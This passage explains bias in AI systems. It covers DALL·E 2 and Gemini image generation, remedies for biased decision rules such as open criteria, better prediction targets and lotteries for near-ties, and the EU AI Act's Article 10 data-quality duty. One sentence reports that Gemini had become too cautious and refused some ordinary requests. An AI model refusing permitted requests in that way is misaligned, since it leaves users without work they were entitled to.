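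In 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique of this general kind in DALL·E 2 for prompts that described a person without stating race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It doesn't give the underlying percentages, so we can't tell how diverse the pictures became.

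This approach takes few resources and works immediately, but it mainly corrects how often each group appears, so men and women could still appear in different roles. The software also has to detect when the prompt already determines who should appear.

Google's Gemini failed to do this in February 2024. When users asked for a German soldier from 1943, some of its pictures showed Black and Asian people in uniforms of the period. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people and began restoring it that August with a newer model. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some ordinary requests.

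Some critics said Gemini was erasing White people, because it sometimes refused to show them even when users asked. Image systems without any correction can also erase groups. For example, T2V-Turbo-V1's videos of an unspecified person included no Black people.

Other critics objected that the pictures misstated facts. Showing a racially diverse German army in 1943 also hides the racism of the Nazi state. Greater diversity can therefore make a historical picture less truthful about the people it was meant to include.

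Both criticisms are compatible with varying the people in a picture of "a firefighter", because the prompt doesn't specify their identity. A sensible system would follow explicit requests, keep to the evidence for particular historical events, and add variety only when neither determines who should appear. Requests such as "a medieval European merchant" would still be difficult, because they allow some variety but an even split between ethnic groups would be misleading.

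### Choosing a better decision rule

Even a biased prediction does less harm if the system doesn't use it to rank people. In the invented coastguard program, the simplest remedy is to stop using predictions about whom a film would save to decide where to send the boat. The designers could instead publish their criteria, such as how long each person can stay afloat and how soon the boat can reach them. Sailors, doctors and the public could then dispute the criteria before an emergency. Paired tests could check whether a person's group still affected the result.

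Open criteria don't guarantee equal treatment. If the boats are all stationed near group A's beaches, a rule based on travel time will favour group A. But the cause would be visible, and the coastguard could respond by moving a boat.

A system should also predict what it is meant to act on. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the maker of the US health program that had used patients' costs as a substitute for their needs. A new version that predicted a combination of health and cost had 84% less racial disparity in illness among patients with the same risk score, one of the largest improvements for any remedy here. This approach requires somebody to define need and measure it well. Diagnoses, for example, can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

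When two claims are equal, the system can draw lots. Suppose a program estimates that treatment has a 62% chance of saving one patient and a 60% chance of saving another, but each estimate could easily be off by 3 points. Always choosing the higher score guarantees treatment for the first patient because of a difference that may not be real. A lottery gives each patient a 50% chance of treatment. If the estimates were exactly right, the lottery would lower the average chance of saving a life from 62% to 61%.

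Designers who use a lottery to settle near-ties need to decide in advance how close two scores must be to count as equal. A wide margin would ignore real differences in need, but the system would rarely draw lots if the margin were narrow. A lottery can't correct a biased score when the gap between the two scores is larger than the margin. It works best when the differences are too small or unreliable to justify a choice.

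The last option is to leave the choice to a person, as Twitter did when it largely stopped automatic cropping. This works well when the person affected can make the choice and has time to do so. It is less reassuring in an emergency department, where a model's bias may come from past decisions by staff. Staff may also accept a computer's ranking without much thought. Showing them the evidence before the ranking could reduce that risk, but it takes time that a patient may not have.

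### The EU's data-quality duty

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some of these checks by law for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, emergency patient triage and deciding where to send emergency services first. Under Article 10, their developers must examine training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

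Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers have to judge this against the system's purpose, the people it will be used on and the places it will be used. Article 10 doesn't require equal numbers from every group, so it still matters which population they use as the baseline. A triage system might need data that match a hospital's patients, with enough cases from smaller groups to test it properly.

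The Act also lets developers use sensitive information, such as ethnicity, with safeguards, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. This could make it easier to get the group labels that weighting and worst-group training require.

The Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
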